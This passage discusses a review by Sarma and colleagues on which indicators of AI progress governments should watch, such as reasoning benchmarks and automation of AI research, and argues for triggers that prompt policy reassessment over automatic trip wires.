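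Sarma and colleagues suggest watching five areas: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic benefits, spending on computing, and abilities that matter for national security. Each is meant to help settle a particular disagreement. Automation of research, for instance, bears on whether AI will speed up its own development. The table of current progress in their April 2026 review is already out of date. In it, leading models are well below experts on ARC-AGI-2 and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But another chapter of the review reports a score of about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and by September GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

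They warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were supposed to last for years, and none of these events alone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. In their view, indicators are useful because they give people a shared way to discuss new evidence.

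Elsewhere in the review, though, they ask governments to set explicit triggers for *reassessment*. They say officials should revise any plans that assume AGI is far away if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or substantially automate more than half of AI research. The two recommendations are compatible, since officials can commit to reconsidering a plan without deciding beforehand what to replace it with. But officials would still need an agreed way to tell when a trigger has been met, and nobody has established what score on Anthropic's index, for example, would mean that AI had substantially automated half of AI research.
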